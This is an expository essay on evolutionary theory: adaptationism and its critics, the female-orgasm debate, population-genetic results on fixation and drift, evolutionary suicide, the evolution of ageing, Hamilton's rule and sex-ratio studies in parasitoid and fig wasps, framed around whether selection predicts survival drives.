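A reading-lamp bulb illustrates the difference between adaptations, by-products and noise. The filament, the vacuum and the glass all help produce light. The bulb also gives off heat, but only as a by-product of producing light. Imperfections in the glass that affect nothing are noise. In the human body, the umbilical cord is an adaptation, the navel is its by-product, and random variation that has no effect is noise.

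Buss and his co-authors hold by-product explanations to the same standard as adaptive ones. Someone who calls a trait a by-product has to identify the adaptation that produced it and explain why the two go together. The navel easily meets this standard. Gould's suggestion that religion, art, commerce and war are by-products of the large human brain falls well short of it, because he did not specify what the brain was originally an adaptation for. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to some of the 1979 examples.

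Biologists applying this test can rarely calculate how probable a feature would be without selection, so they often judge by how striking the fit seems. The test is also much better at confirming elaborate adaptations than simple ones. Selection certainly made blackness common in peppered moths, but the trait has none of the woodpecker's complexity.

Buss and his co-authors also give an example that bears on self-preservation. They hypothesize that people have an evolved readiness to fear snakes but not cars or electrical sockets, which are far more dangerous to city dwellers today. If they are right, selection gave people a response to one ancient danger, while people learn to keep away from traffic. The ability to learn what is dangerous could itself be an adaptation, and would be closer to a general survival drive. But that ability would have to pass the test of special design separately,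 since a fear of snakes is no evidence for it.

### Three kinds of adaptationism

Godfrey-Smith argued that the dispute had lasted so long partly because people were arguing about three different positions under one name.

*Empirical adaptationism* is the claim that selection is powerful and acts everywhere, that few constraints limit the variation it works on, and that biologists can therefore largely predict and explain the results of evolution by considering selection alone.

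*Explanatory adaptationism* is the view that the most important question in biology is why organisms look designed and suit their surroundings so well, and that selection is the answer. Someone can accept this and also believe that selection is rare and usually weak, provided that it produced traits such as eyes and wings.

*Methodological adaptationism* is the advice that the best way for scientists to study organisms is to look for adaptation and good design. It is not a claim about how much of either they will find.

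None of the three views implies another. Godfrey-Smith cites Dawkins as someone who holds the explanatory view without the empirical one. The geneticist Motoo Kimura had proposed that most molecular genetic variation results from mutation and drift, and Dawkins was content for him to be right. Even if selection accounted for only one per cent of molecular change, that would be the part that built eyes. In *Constraints on Perfection*, Dawkins adds that, for anyone who studies bodies and behaviour, a mutation with no effect on the body does not count as a mutation. He thought the real question was whether biologists should presume that selection produced an effect large enough to see. Godfrey-Smith thinks that Dawkins and Dennett sometimes slide from the explanatory view to the larger claim that design is everywhere, and that this justifies some of Lewontin's exasperation with them.

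A biologist can have great confidence in selection and still reject the methodological rule. Williams thought selection was the only source of adaptation, but he told biologists not to invoke adaptation until they had to. Conversely, a biologist who expects constraints to be common may still begin with an optimality model, because the way an animal departs from the optimum can help identify the constraint.

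Scientists can test adaptationism's empirical claim, at least in principle. In 1994, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed testing it trait by trait, by comparing a model that includes only selection with one that includes all the known causes of evolution. If the selection-only model predicts nearly as well for the great majority of traits, adaptationism is true as a general claim.

Orzack and Sober, in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, distinguish selection being an important cause of a trait from its being the only important one. They imagine a trait whose best form occurs in individuals with two different versions of a gene. The sickle-cell gene works this way where malaria is common, because a single copy protects its carrier. On average, half the children of two such carriers inherit one copy, a quarter inherit two and a quarter inherit none. Selection keeps the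 gene in the population, but not everyone can inherit the best combination, so a forecast based only on what is best would be wrong about half of these children.

The philosopher Robert Brandon and the biologist Mark Rausher objected that the test favours adaptationism, because a model based only on drift might fit equally well and the test would not count this in its favour. Godfrey-Smith proposes comparing equally complex models that emphasise different causes. He also suggests looking for species that are closely related to one species but live like another. If they usually resemble the one they live like, selection has overridden ancestry. Neither method gives a general answer until researchers have applied it to a wide range of traits.

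The explanatory view is harder to test because which question matters most depends partly on who is asking. Kimura thought a true account of neutral genes was valuable whether or not it explained adaptation. Godfrey-Smith thinks the explanatory view appeals mainly for philosophical reasons, since natural selection removed the best argument for a designer of living things. Downes (2015), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design*, argues that evolutionary psychologists hold something close to this view and that it is a poor way to organise research on human behaviour.

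The empirical claim can support methodological adaptationism, since it makes sense to try the likeliest explanation first. Mayr defends the rule by its record of success. Gould and Lewontin disputed both arguments because they thought that selection explained less than biologists assumed and that the rule encouraged bad habits.

### The female orgasm

The debate over the female orgasm shows how these positions apply to a single trait. Male orgasm accompanies ejaculation and so has an obvious link to reproduction, but women can conceive without orgasm. In 1979 the anthropologist Donald Symons proposed that female orgasm is a by-product of selection on men. The penis and the clitoris grow from the same embryonic structure. On his account, selection on men maintained the nerves and reflexes that orgasm requires, and women have them for the same sort of reason that men have nipples.

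The zoologist Desmond Morris suggested that female orgasm strengthens the bond between partners and keeps a woman lying down afterwards, so that she retains more sperm. Robin Baker and Mark Bellis proposed in the 1990s that contractions during orgasm draw sperm inwards, which would let a woman's body favour some men's sperm over others'.

In *The Case of the Female Orgasm* (2005), Lloyd reviewed 21 accounts, 20 of them adaptive, and found no good evidence for any of the adaptive ones. She compiled 32 surveys and found that only about a quarter of women often reach orgasm in intercourse without additional stimulation, while 5 to 10 per cent never have orgasms at all. These figures are a problem for any account in which orgasm rewards intercourse or helps conception. She also found that one couple had supplied nearly three-quarters of the samples in one of Baker and Bellis's main data sets.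 Another problem for Morris's idea is that many women reach orgasm most easily when they are on top.

The biologist Paul Sherman replied for the adaptationists in 1989, arguing that Symons's account describes how female orgasm develops in each woman and leaves open whether selection has maintained it. In 2011 Brendan Zietsch and Pekka Santtila tested the by-product account with a large survey of Finnish twins and siblings. If the same genes underlie orgasm in both sexes, brothers and sisters should resemble each other in how readily they reach it, but the survey showed hardly any resemblance. Kim Wallen, Lloyd and a colleague replied that the survey had measured different things in men and women. In 2013 Zietsch and Santtila reported that women who have orgasms more often do not have appreciably more children. This is a problem for adaptive accounts, although contraception may have broken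 a link that once existed.

In 2015 Lloyd argued that the research rule itself had distorted the debate. A researcher who asks "what is the function of this trait?" can accept only a function as an answer. When one proposed function fails, the researcher looks for another, and concluding that the trait has none seems like giving up. Lloyd recommended asking which evolutionary factors account for the trait, because by-products and drift then count as full answers and need evidence just as functions do. Mayr's version of the programme did allow a researcher to conclude that a trait is a by-product, but only once the functional explanations had run out, and nobody can say when that has happened if it is always possible to think of another.

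In 2016 the biologists Mihaela Pavličev and Günter Wagner asked instead what the reflex behind female orgasm did in distant ancestors. In cats, rabbits and some other mammals, copulation triggers a surge of hormones that releases the eggs. Human ovaries release eggs on a monthly cycle, whether or not copulation occurs. Pavličev and Wagner proposed that ovulation triggered by copulation came first, and that female orgasm is a remnant of the reflex behind it, which lost its reproductive role when ovulation became cyclical.

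They tested part of this with colleagues in 2019. The antidepressant fluoxetine makes orgasm harder for many women, so it should also interfere with ovulation in rabbits if the two reflexes are related. Female rabbits given the drug for two weeks before mating released about 30 per cent fewer eggs than untreated ones. To check whether the drug had affected the ovaries instead, the researchers injected other rabbits with a hormone that triggers ovulation directly. Fluoxetine made no significant difference in these animals, which suggests that it acts on the signal from the brain.

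The experiment could have contradicted Pavličev and Wagner's hypothesis, and few of the older accounts faced such a risk. The evidence is still indirect, because fluoxetine affects many systems, and two reflexes can be sensitive to the same drug without having a common origin. It also doesn't settle whether female orgasm acquired a new function after losing the old one. If Pavličev and Wagner are right, the trait began as an adaptation with a reproductive function, which would support those who insisted on asking about functions, but Symons would still be right that it has no such function in women now.

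### Explaining a known trait and predicting an unknown one

The researchers in that debate knew the trait existed and had decades of surveys, a good knowledge of its anatomy, and other mammals for comparison. They still proposed some twenty functions, most of which must be wrong, although each seemed plausible to somebody. A forecaster could not observe the trait, and observing it was the main thing that allowed the researchers to reject bad explanations.

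The success of the research rule does not fill that gap. Suppose that one puzzling trait in five has a function. A researcher who looks for a function in a hundred such traits will make about twenty discoveries, perhaps more than any other method would yield. Someone who used the rule to predict that each trait has a function would be wrong four times out of five. Mayr's list of organs shows that the search has often succeeded, but it does not include the searches that found nothing.

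A prediction therefore depends on the empirical claim being true for the kind of trait in question. Godfrey-Smith warns against applying the method to traits that are likely to be adaptations and then concluding from its success that it works for all traits. Maynard Smith may have been right that optimality models suited the behaviour he studied, but that would be little evidence that they suit a behaviour nobody has seen in a new kind of organism.

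Explanatory adaptationism implies that if we found a complex, well-organised survival drive, selection would be the best explanation of it, as Gould would have accepted. It leaves open how often selection produces such drives, so it is not enough to predict them.

Mayr's best example shows what a justified prediction looks like. Fleas have bristles and spines that match their host's hair, and unrelated fleas on the same kind of host have often evolved the same specialisations. Robert Traub, who studied fleas, wrote in 1980 that the match was close enough for a specialist to glance at a new species of flea and correctly describe features of its host. Traub could infer something he had not seen because he knew of many separate lineages that had evolved the same solution to the same problem, and because the new species was another flea. To predict survival drives with similar confidence, a forecaster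 would need a record of many unrelated lineages under similar selection, showing which evolved a general drive and which did not, and a reason to think that the new case belongs among them.

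## What the mathematics of selection predicts

Traub could describe the host of an unfamiliar flea because he knew many similar cases. A forecaster without such cases can use population genetics, the mathematical theory of how gene frequencies change. Its equations help test two doubtful assumptions in the survival presumption: that selection rather than chance explains a trait, and that selection favours whatever keeps the individual alive.

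### How often a useful mutation spreads

A mutation begins as a single copy. Suppose each copy raises its bearer's fitness by a proportion *s*, so that *s* = 0.01 means one per cent more expected offspring. In a large population of steady size, an ordinary gene copy leaves an average of one copy in the next generation, while a copy of the mutation leaves an average of 1 + *s*. The actual number varies by chance. If it follows the Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent random events, an ordinary copy leaves none about 37 per cent of the time, and a one per cent advantage barely changes that.

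Let *P* be the chance that the mutation's line of descent lasts. The line dies out only if every copy in the next generation founds a line that dies out, which gives the equation 1 − *P* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*P*). For small *s* the solution is close to *P* = 2*s*, as the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927. So a mutation with a one per cent advantage has about a two per cent chance of spreading to the whole population, or becoming fixed. Chance eliminates the other 98 per cent of such mutations, mostly while they are still rare.

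Gould and Lewontin used this result against the idea that the right mutation will "eventually" occur and spread. Suppose a particular mutation arises once in every 100 million gene copies and gives a one per cent advantage. A population of 10,000 animals carries 20,000 copies of the gene, so the mutation appears about once in 5,000 generations, and it spreads through the population in one of every fifty appearances. The average wait for a mutation that spreads is 250,000 generations, or more than six million years for a species with 25-year generations. In a population of ten million, the wait is 250 generations. Both figures assume that only one particular mutation can improve the trait. Selection can work much faster where many different mutations could improve it or the population already contains useful variants.

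The 2*s* rule holds for useful mutations in large populations. A more general formula comes from Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*. For a new mutation in a population of *N* breeding individuals, each with two copies of every gene, the chance of fixation is approximately

*U* = 2*s* / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*)).

If *s* is positive and *N* is very large, the exponential term vanishes and leaves 2*s*. As *s* approaches zero, *U* approaches 1/(2*N*), the chance that a given one of the 2*N* copies in the population will be the ancestor of all later copies. The formula also works for harmful mutations, where *s* is negative.

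A mutation that reduces its bearer's fitness by 0.01 per cent has a 4*Ns* of −0.4 in a population of 1,000. Its chance of fixation, *U*, is about 0.00041, compared with 0.0005 for a neutral mutation, so it becomes fixed 81 per cent as often. In a population of 100,000, 4*Ns* is −40 and the chance of fixation is less than one in 10^20. A mutation with an equally small benefit becomes fixed only slightly more often than a neutral one in the small population, but forty times as often in the large one.

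| Breeding population | Fixation of a mutation costing 0.01%, relative to a neutral one | Fixation of a mutation gaining 0.01%, relative to a neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 40 |

Selection and drift are about equally strong when 4*Ns* is near one, so their relative strength depends on the population size, *N*, and the size of the mutation's effect on fitness, *s*.

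Kimura also let the advantage vary from one generation to the next, as it might for a cautious disposition that helps when predators are common but wastes feeding time when they are rare. Such variation lowers the chance of fixation even in a population too large for ordinary drift to matter. If the average advantage is a tenth of its variance, and the new type makes up one per cent of the gene copies, it has only about a three per cent chance of fixation.

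### Drift in real populations

Populations grow and shrink, and some individuals breed far more than others, so a headcount is a poor value for *N*. Biologists instead use the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would show the same amount of drift. *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (Lewin and Eyre-Walker, 2026) estimated it for 120 species from the genetic differences between individuals and the mutation rate. The estimates ranged from 12,500 for the green monkey to 88 million for a single-celled *Paramecium*. The median was 61,000 for mammals and 16 million for protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms. Species with ten times the estimated headcount had an effective size only about 1.23 times as large.

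For the median mammal, 4*Ns* equals one when *s* is about four in a million. Selection therefore far outweighs drift for a mutation that changes fitness by one per cent, once the mutation is reasonably common. If a way of responding to predators changes fitness that much, drift is unlikely to have made it universal against selection, which supports the survival presumption.

The case is weaker for a trait that depends on many genes, as Gould and Lewontin pointed out, because each gene may have only a tiny effect. Suppose a behaviour raises fitness by one per cent and a thousand genes contribute equally to it. A harmful mutation in one of them lowers fitness by about 0.001 per cent. Such a mutation becomes fixed at about 23 per cent of the neutral rate in the median mammal and about 77 per cent in the green monkey. These mutations would slowly degrade the behaviour, but only up to a point,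 because selection usually becomes stronger as a trait moves further from its best value, and it acts on whatever variation remains. The formula suggests a behaviour that works reasonably well but has many small faults, so it falls short of what an optimality model assumes.

### Surplus DNA and complex organs

The argument has had most influence in the study of genomes. Lynch (2007), in *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity*, complained that most biologists interpret virtually every aspect of living diversity as adaptive, and argued that genome sequences and population genetics had made this view untenable. Animals carry large amounts of DNA that does not code for proteins, much of it transposable elements, which insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. On Lynch's account, each extra stretch of DNA is slightly harmful because it gives mutations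 one more place to do damage. Selection eliminates such stretches in large populations, but in small ones they drift to fixation like neutral mutations, and the genome grows even though the extra DNA gives no advantage.

The prediction about genome size has done badly. In *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size*, Marino, Debaecker and colleagues (2025) compared 807 species of birds, mammals, fishes, insects and molluscs. They measured drift by how often mutations that alter proteins had become fixed, relative to mutations that do not. Transposable elements accounted for much of the variation in genome size. But after allowing for similarities between related species, they found no evidence that stronger drift leads to more of these elements, apart from a few weak associations in fishes and birds. Lewin and Eyre-Walker also found no link between effective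 population size and genome size.

They did find signs of weaker selection in small populations, where variants that alter proteins, many of them harmful, are relatively more common. *Half a Century of Controversy*, a review of the dispute over neutral evolution, reports that the DNA that regulates genes remains well preserved in rodents but decays in primates, whose populations are smaller. *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* (Sella, Petrov and colleagues, 2009) reviews evidence that selection acts on much of the genome in fruit flies, which have large populations. The general theory therefore has support, although population size has not explained the feature that made it famous.

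Drift alone is unlikely to build a complex organ, because that takes many useful changes and drift fixes useful and useless changes alike. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates the difference selection makes with a thought experiment that Dawkins made famous. Imagine a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing 26 letters, and one correct setting. At one random guess a second, finding it would take about 10^25 years. If every wheel that shows the right letter stays put while the others keep turning, the search takes an average of ten minutes or less, even if the wheels must be set in a fixed order. Selection works similarly, since it tends to keep each improvement while others arise.

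Unlike evolution, the lock has a target, and the example assumes that each correct letter is useful immediately. Arthur relaxes that assumption by comparing the search to a word puzzle. Changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time takes four steps if any string of letters is allowed. If every intermediate must be a real word, it takes five, by way of HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. For some pairs of words there may be no path. Arthur also shows that the ratchet fails if correct letters are lost too easily. Drift can sometimes help. *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* raises the possibility that drift allows mutations to accumulate that later become part of something new. But a long series of useful changes still needs selection to preserve and combine them.

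The same is true of an elaborate survival drive, but that does not make one likely to evolve. The useful mutations must first occur, persist while they are still rare, and work at every intermediate stage.

### A mutation that spreads and helps no one

Once a variant is common enough for chance to matter little, its share of the population, *p*, changes by about *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation, where *s* is its advantage over its rivals. The share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at each end and fastest in the middle. With a one per cent advantage, a variant takes about 920 generations to go from one per cent of the population to 99 per cent. The only measure of quality in the equation is *s*, and there is no term for how well the variant's bearers live.

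Lewontin gives the example of a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. To put numbers on it, suppose a pond has room for 1,000 adults, which reproduce asexually and die after laying 100 eggs each. Of the 100,000 eggs, 1,000 become adults, so each egg has a one per cent chance of becoming an adult. If one animal has a mutation that makes it lay 200 eggs, it leaves about two adult offspring on average, while the others leave one. If chance does not eliminate the mutation early, the ratio of mutants to others doubles every generation, and within about ten generations most of the animals are mutants.

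Once every adult carries the mutation that doubles egg number, the pond receives 200,000 eggs but has room for only 1,000 adults. Each adult still leaves one surviving offspring on average, so the mutation has brought no lasting gain in descendants, and an egg's chance of surviving has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Lewontin added that the extra young might attract a predator, in which case the population could shrink while selection continued to favour laying more eggs.

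In Lewontin's example, selection halved the survival rate of the young. The mutation would have spread just as well if it had shortened the adults' lives after laying, since they no longer contributed to reproduction. The example depends on resources that do not grow with the number of eggs. In an uncrowded pond, the extra eggs would have produced extra adults, at least for a while.

### Fisher's theorem and its limits

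The egg example seems to conflict with Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930. According to the theorem, selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, meaning the differences that parents reliably pass on. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness apparently can never fall. Many readers concluded that selection steadily improves a population.

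In the pond, crowding cancels the improvement that selection produces. When half the adults are mutants, the adults lay 150,000 eggs in total, of which one in 150 survives. Mutants leave 1.33 adult offspring on average and the others leave 0.67, so average fitness is 1 and the variance is 0.11. In the next generation, two-thirds of the adults are mutants and the average number of eggs per adult is 167. If one egg in 150 still survived, average fitness would be 1.11, the rise of 0.11 that the theorem requires. But with 167,000 eggs in the pond, only one in 167 survives, so average fitness is still 1.

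In 1972 the population geneticist George Price explained that Fisher's theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness, the part that selection causes by changing gene frequencies while everything else, including pressure from competitors, stays the same. Fisher himself had written that a worsening environment generally cancels the gain in fitness, and he counted the improvement of rival organisms as part of that worsening. The theorem is correct, but it does not predict that organisms become better off, longer-lived or more numerous.

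The assumption that selection makes a population better off is most misleading when an individual's success depends on what others do. Forest trees, for example, gain light by growing taller than their neighbours. If they all grow taller, they have all put more wood into their trunks and none gets more light. A tree that stayed short would do worse, so selection maintains the wasteful trunks.

### Selection that leads to extinction

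Competition of this kind can drive a population extinct. Imagine a species of fish in which each male guards the eggs that females lay in his nest and spends the rest of his time courting females and driving off other males. Suppose that a fully guarded clutch would produce 3.6 young that survive to breed, that survival is proportional to the time the male spends guarding, and that his share of the clutches is proportional to the time he spends competing.

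At first the males spend a tenth of their time competing. Each clutch produces 3.24 breeding adults, more than the two needed to replace the parents, and the species fills its lake. A male who competes for a fifth of his time attracts twice as many clutches as the others and raises 2.88 breeding adults from each, or 5.76 in all, so his type spreads. In general, a male who competes for a fraction *f* of his time when the average is *F* raises 3.6 × *f*(1 − *f*)/*F* breeding adults. This number is highest at *f* = ½ whatever the others do.

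Selection therefore raises the time males spend competing until it reaches half of their time. Each clutch then produces 1.8 breeding adults, and the population shrinks by a tenth every generation. From 10,000 fish it would fall to about one in under 90 generations. A male who guarded for 60 per cent of his time would raise 1.73 young, fewer than the average of 1.8, so selection keeps eliminating the extra guarding that could save the population.

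In most real species, a shrinking population leaves more food for the survivors. If the extra food let a fully guarded clutch produce four breeding adults instead of 3.6, the decline would stop and the population would settle at a smaller size rather than go extinct. Whether selection destroys a population depends on how much the survival of the young improves as numbers fall.

Theoretical biologists use the term evolutionary suicide for cases where selection drives a population extinct. Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams published two models of it in 1994. In one, individuals with more of some costly trait outcompete those with less. In the other, foragers called "timid consumers" lose so much feeding to their adaptive caution towards predators that the population can die out. These models conflict with a passing remark by Gould and Lewontin in 1979 that human cultures can drive themselves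 to extinction in ways that genetic selection cannot. The models do not show how often this has happened in nature, and evidence would be hard to find because the populations would be gone.

The timid foragers are an awkward case for the survival presumption. Selection does favour self-protection there, because each animal does better by being careful, but the caution spreads at the expense of the population's survival. A forecaster who expects selection to produce survivors has to specify whether she means individuals, populations or genes, because the answer can differ between them, even within one model.

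### Why selection allows ageing

Ageing is the most thoroughly analysed case of selection acting on survival itself. Selection has not eliminated it, though decline and death seem to be what selection should prevent. The biologist Peter Medawar pointed out in 1952 that animals would die of accidents, predators and disease even if they never aged. Few would reach old age, so a gene that does harm only then has little effect on how many descendants its carriers leave, and selection against it is weak.

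Suppose an animal has a brood of the same size every year and a 50 per cent chance of surviving from each brood to the next. Half of its expected offspring come from the first brood, a quarter from the second, an eighth from the third, and one part in 1,024 from all the broods after the tenth. A gene that kills every bearer immediately after its tenth brood reduces expected offspring by about 0.1 per cent. If the same gene also makes the first brood one per cent larger, that adds 0.5 per cent. The net gain is 0.4 per cent, so selection favours the gene even though it makes death certain at a fixed age. By the 2*s* rule, each new copy has about a 0.8 per cent chance of taking over a large population.

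Williams (1957) attributed ageing to genes of this type. His example was a gene that helps harden a growing animal's bones but also hardens its arteries in old age. He predicted faster ageing in species that develop quickly and in species whose chances of future reproduction decline steeply. He also expected that wild animals would seldom live long after they stop breeding.

Some harmful genes could become common without any benefit early in life. For example, if only about one wild animal in a million lives past its twentieth brood, a gene that kills after that brood reduces fitness by about one part in a million. In a mammal population of median effective size, Kimura's formula gives such a gene nearly 90 per cent of a neutral mutation's chance of fixation. It would kill hardly any animals in the wild. But if people took the animals into captivity and protected them from accidents and predators,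 they would start dying at an age that their ancestors almost never reached.

In *The moulding of senescence by natural selection* (1966), the British evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton generalized the argument by calculating how much a small change in the risk of death at a given age affects fitness. The effect depends on how much reproduction is still to come. In the example, all of it lies ahead of a newborn, half remains after the first brood and a quarter after the second. Because the remaining amount never increases as an animal gets older, a change in mortality affects fitness at least as much if it comes earlier. Hamilton concluded that no conceivable organism could escape ageing.

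Later theorists have disputed that conclusion because it depends on how genes act. Hamilton compared equal absolute changes in the risk of death, but if a gene cuts the current risk by, say, ten per cent, the benefit can be larger at an older age, when the risk is higher. Hamilton also acknowledged that his simple theory could not explain why mortality is especially high among infants, since selection for survival is strongest before breeding begins. There is good support for the more modest claim that selection protects a life roughly in proportion to the offspring it is still likely to produce.

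How much risk an animal should take depends on how many more broods it can expect. With 50 per cent yearly survival and equal yearly broods, it can expect one more after the present one (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth and so on). Selection then favours an act that kills the parent if it more than doubles the present brood. With 90 per cent survival, the animal can expect nine more broods, so the act must make the present brood more than ten times as large. The theory therefore predicts much more cautious parents in the long-lived species, and it is consistent with some animals dying in the act of reproducing.

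### Hamilton's rule

Two years before his paper on ageing, Hamilton had published a rule for behaviour that costs one individual offspring and gains them for another. A gene that causes such behaviour spreads if

*rb* > *c*.

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the helper's gene than a random member of the population is.

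Full siblings have a relatedness of one half. An animal passes a given gene to half its offspring on average. Its sibling has a one in two chance of having inherited the same copy from their parents, and if it did, it also passes the gene to half its offspring on average. A niece or nephew therefore counts half as much as an offspring in spreading the gene. Suppose an animal that could expect two more offspring dies to save siblings with the same prospects. Saving two siblings breaks even, because they can expect four offspring between them, which count as two. Saving three gives six offspring, which count as three, so a gene for making the sacrifice will spread. First cousins have a relatedness of one eighth, so the animal would have to save more than eight. Haldane reportedly joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, which are the break-even numbers.

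The simple version of the rule assumes that costs and benefits are small and add up. When they interact, as when two helpers together achieve more than twice as much as one, theorists can keep the rule exact by redefining *b* and *c* as statistical averages across the population. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued that standard models of selection make the rule unnecessary, and more than 130 biologists signed a reply defending its usefulness. Critics of the general version object that it takes *b* and *c* from the data it is supposed to explain, so it predicts little. Neither side disputes that selection can favour self-sacrifice. Some theorists describe the same process as selection within and among groups, and researchers have also tried this approach in experiments.

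Hamilton's rule also qualifies his account of ageing. An old animal that can no longer breed may still help spread copies of its genes by feeding its grandchildren, so selection can favour survival past the last birth.

The selective value of an individual's survival is therefore the number of offspring it can still expect to have, plus the extra offspring its relatives will have because of its help, weighted by relatedness. Food and territory have value in the same way, to the extent that their owner can turn them into descendants or pass them to kin. The value of survival is often high, especially for a young animal with most of its breeding ahead of it, and selection should then strongly favour staying alive. But it can also fall to zero, or below the value of something that requires the animal to die.

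The equations contain no term for how an animal stays alive. If a gene for better camouflage and a gene for a general fear of danger add the same number of descendants, they have the same selection coefficient *s*, and the theory predicts that they will spread equally.

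## Field studies of evolved behaviour

Biologists can use the mathematics of selection to predict a behaviour if they know its advantages and disadvantages. For a few species, they have measured these, calculated what selection should favour, and compared the result with what the animals do. Many of the best tests concern sex and mating, because eggs and matings are easier to count than descendants.

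### How many sons to produce

Ronald Fisher explained why most animals have about as many sons as daughters. When sons are scarce, the average son has more offspring than the average daughter, so parents who tend to have sons get more grandchildren. Sons then become more common until the advantage disappears. The argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population.

In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, Hamilton (1967) considered animals for which this assumption fails. Many small wasps lay their eggs in or on another insect, the host. The young grow up there and mate with one another, and then the daughters fly off to find new hosts. If only one mother has laid on a host, her sons compete only with their brothers, so any beyond the number needed to mate with her daughters are wasted. Hamilton calculated that when *n* mothers lay equal broods on each host, the share of sons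 should settle at

(*n* − 1)/2*n*.

To derive this, suppose one mother makes a fraction *x* of her brood sons, and each of the others makes a fraction *y*. Counting in broods, she has 1 − *x* daughters. Her sons also win a share of the matings on the host, equal to their share of all the males there. Her total success is

(1 − *x*) + [*x* / (*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*)] × [(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *y*)].

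The first square bracket is her sons' share of the males, and the second is the number of females available to them. A value of *y* is stable if no mother can do better with a different value, so her success must peak at *x* = *y*. Setting the slope to zero there gives (*n* − 1)(1 − *y*) = (*n* + 1)*y*, so *y* = (*n* − 1)/2*n*.

The formula gives 25 per cent sons for two mothers, 40 per cent for five, and 49.5 per cent for a hundred, which is almost the even split that Fisher expected. It gives zero for a lone mother, which Hamilton took to mean just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

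Suppose two mothers lay 100 eggs each, their offspring mate only with one another, and each mother's score is her number of daughters plus the matings her sons get. If both produce 50 sons, each scores 100. A mother who switches to 25 sons has 75 daughters, and her sons get a third of the 125 matings, so she scores about 117 and her type spreads. Once both produce 25 sons, each scores 150. A mother who then went back to 50 sons would score about 133, and one who cut down to 10 would score about 137.

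The share of sons that produces the most young is not stable. If two mothers each had one son, both would score 198, but if one of them had nine instead, she would score 262, so having one son could not last as a strategy.

Hamilton also simulated two mothers with wasp genetics and found a stable share of sons between 0.205 and 0.215, not the 0.25 his formula predicted, but he did not know why. In wasps, unfertilised eggs become sons and fertilised eggs become daughters, so inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons. He later corrected the formula by multiplying it by (1 + *F*)/(1 + 2*F*), where *F* measures inbreeding. When two mothers always share a host, *F* is one-fifth and the corrected share is 3/14, or 0.214, which is within the simulated range.

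### Wasps on fly pupae

Hamilton's first evidence was a list of about two dozen insect and mite species in which brothers usually mate with sisters. Nearly all of them produce very few males. He also compared related species of bark beetle. In *Poecilips gedeanus*, which he classed with the inbreeding species, only 21 of 196 beetles reared from 18 broods were male. In *Carposinus perakensis*, whose young disperse and probably mate in new burrows, 26 of 58 were male.

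Hamilton also cited experiments by H. G. Wylie on *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae. Control females produced 20 per cent sons. When other females were present and the pupae already held eggs, this rose to 59 per cent. The change was in the predicted direction, but Hamilton's formula never gives more than 50 per cent sons, and he admitted that it could not account for Wylie's numbers.

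In 1980 the biologist John Werren made a more precise prediction about *Nasonia*, that a second mother should lay a higher proportion of sons when her brood is small relative to the first mother's. Suppose the first mother has laid 100 eggs on a pupa, including 10 sons, and the second adds only 10. If these are all daughters, she gets 10 mated daughters, but if they are all sons, they make up half the males and get 45 of the 90 matings. If she adds 100 eggs instead, her best choice is about 22 sons. *Parasitoid Sex Ratios*, a university teaching page, states that a second mother with a very small brood should produce only sons.

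Werren found that lone mothers produced about nine per cent sons. Second mothers produced nearly all sons when they added few eggs, and a smaller share of sons as they added more. This is stronger evidence than a general bias towards daughters would be, because the same species behaved in opposite ways in two situations, as predicted.

Later tests have fit the theory less closely. *Sex ratios under asymmetrical local mate competition* reports that *Nasonia* females respond to the number and proportion of hosts that already hold eggs, and to the time between the broods' emergence. These responses agreed with the theory in direction but not always in size. Theory also predicts that a female who has mated with her brother should lay fewer sons than one who has mated with a stranger, but repeated experiments have found no such difference.

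A shortage of sperm can also produce extra sons (Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues, 2022, *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios*), since an unfertilised egg becomes a son. A researcher who sees a male-heavy brood therefore has to rule out a sperm shortage in the mother.

Orzack, who with Sober proposed the trait-by-trait test of adaptationism, objected to the use of averages in this work. If half the wasps lay 10 per cent sons and half lay 40 per cent, the average is the 25 per cent that the formula predicts for two mothers, although no wasp behaves as predicted. Inherited differences between wasps would show that selection has not fixed one best strategy. In *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, Pannebakker, Watt and colleagues (2011) found that some of the variation in sex ratio between females is genetic, with the strongest effect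 from a region of one chromosome and weaker effects from two other chromosomes.

### Fig wasps

Fig wasps provide a natural version of the experiment. A female enters a young fig, pollinates its flowers, lays single eggs in many of them, and in most species dies inside. Her young mate within the fig, and the females then leave through a tunnel the males have chewed. A researcher who opens the fig just before they leave can count the dead mothers and their sons and daughters.

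Two early studies, Frank's *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II* (1985) and Herre's *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios* (1987), found that sex ratios varied in the direction the models predicted. Frank, however, found that the share of sons was consistently lower than predicted. Herre's study covered thirteen species, with one or two mothers in each fig.

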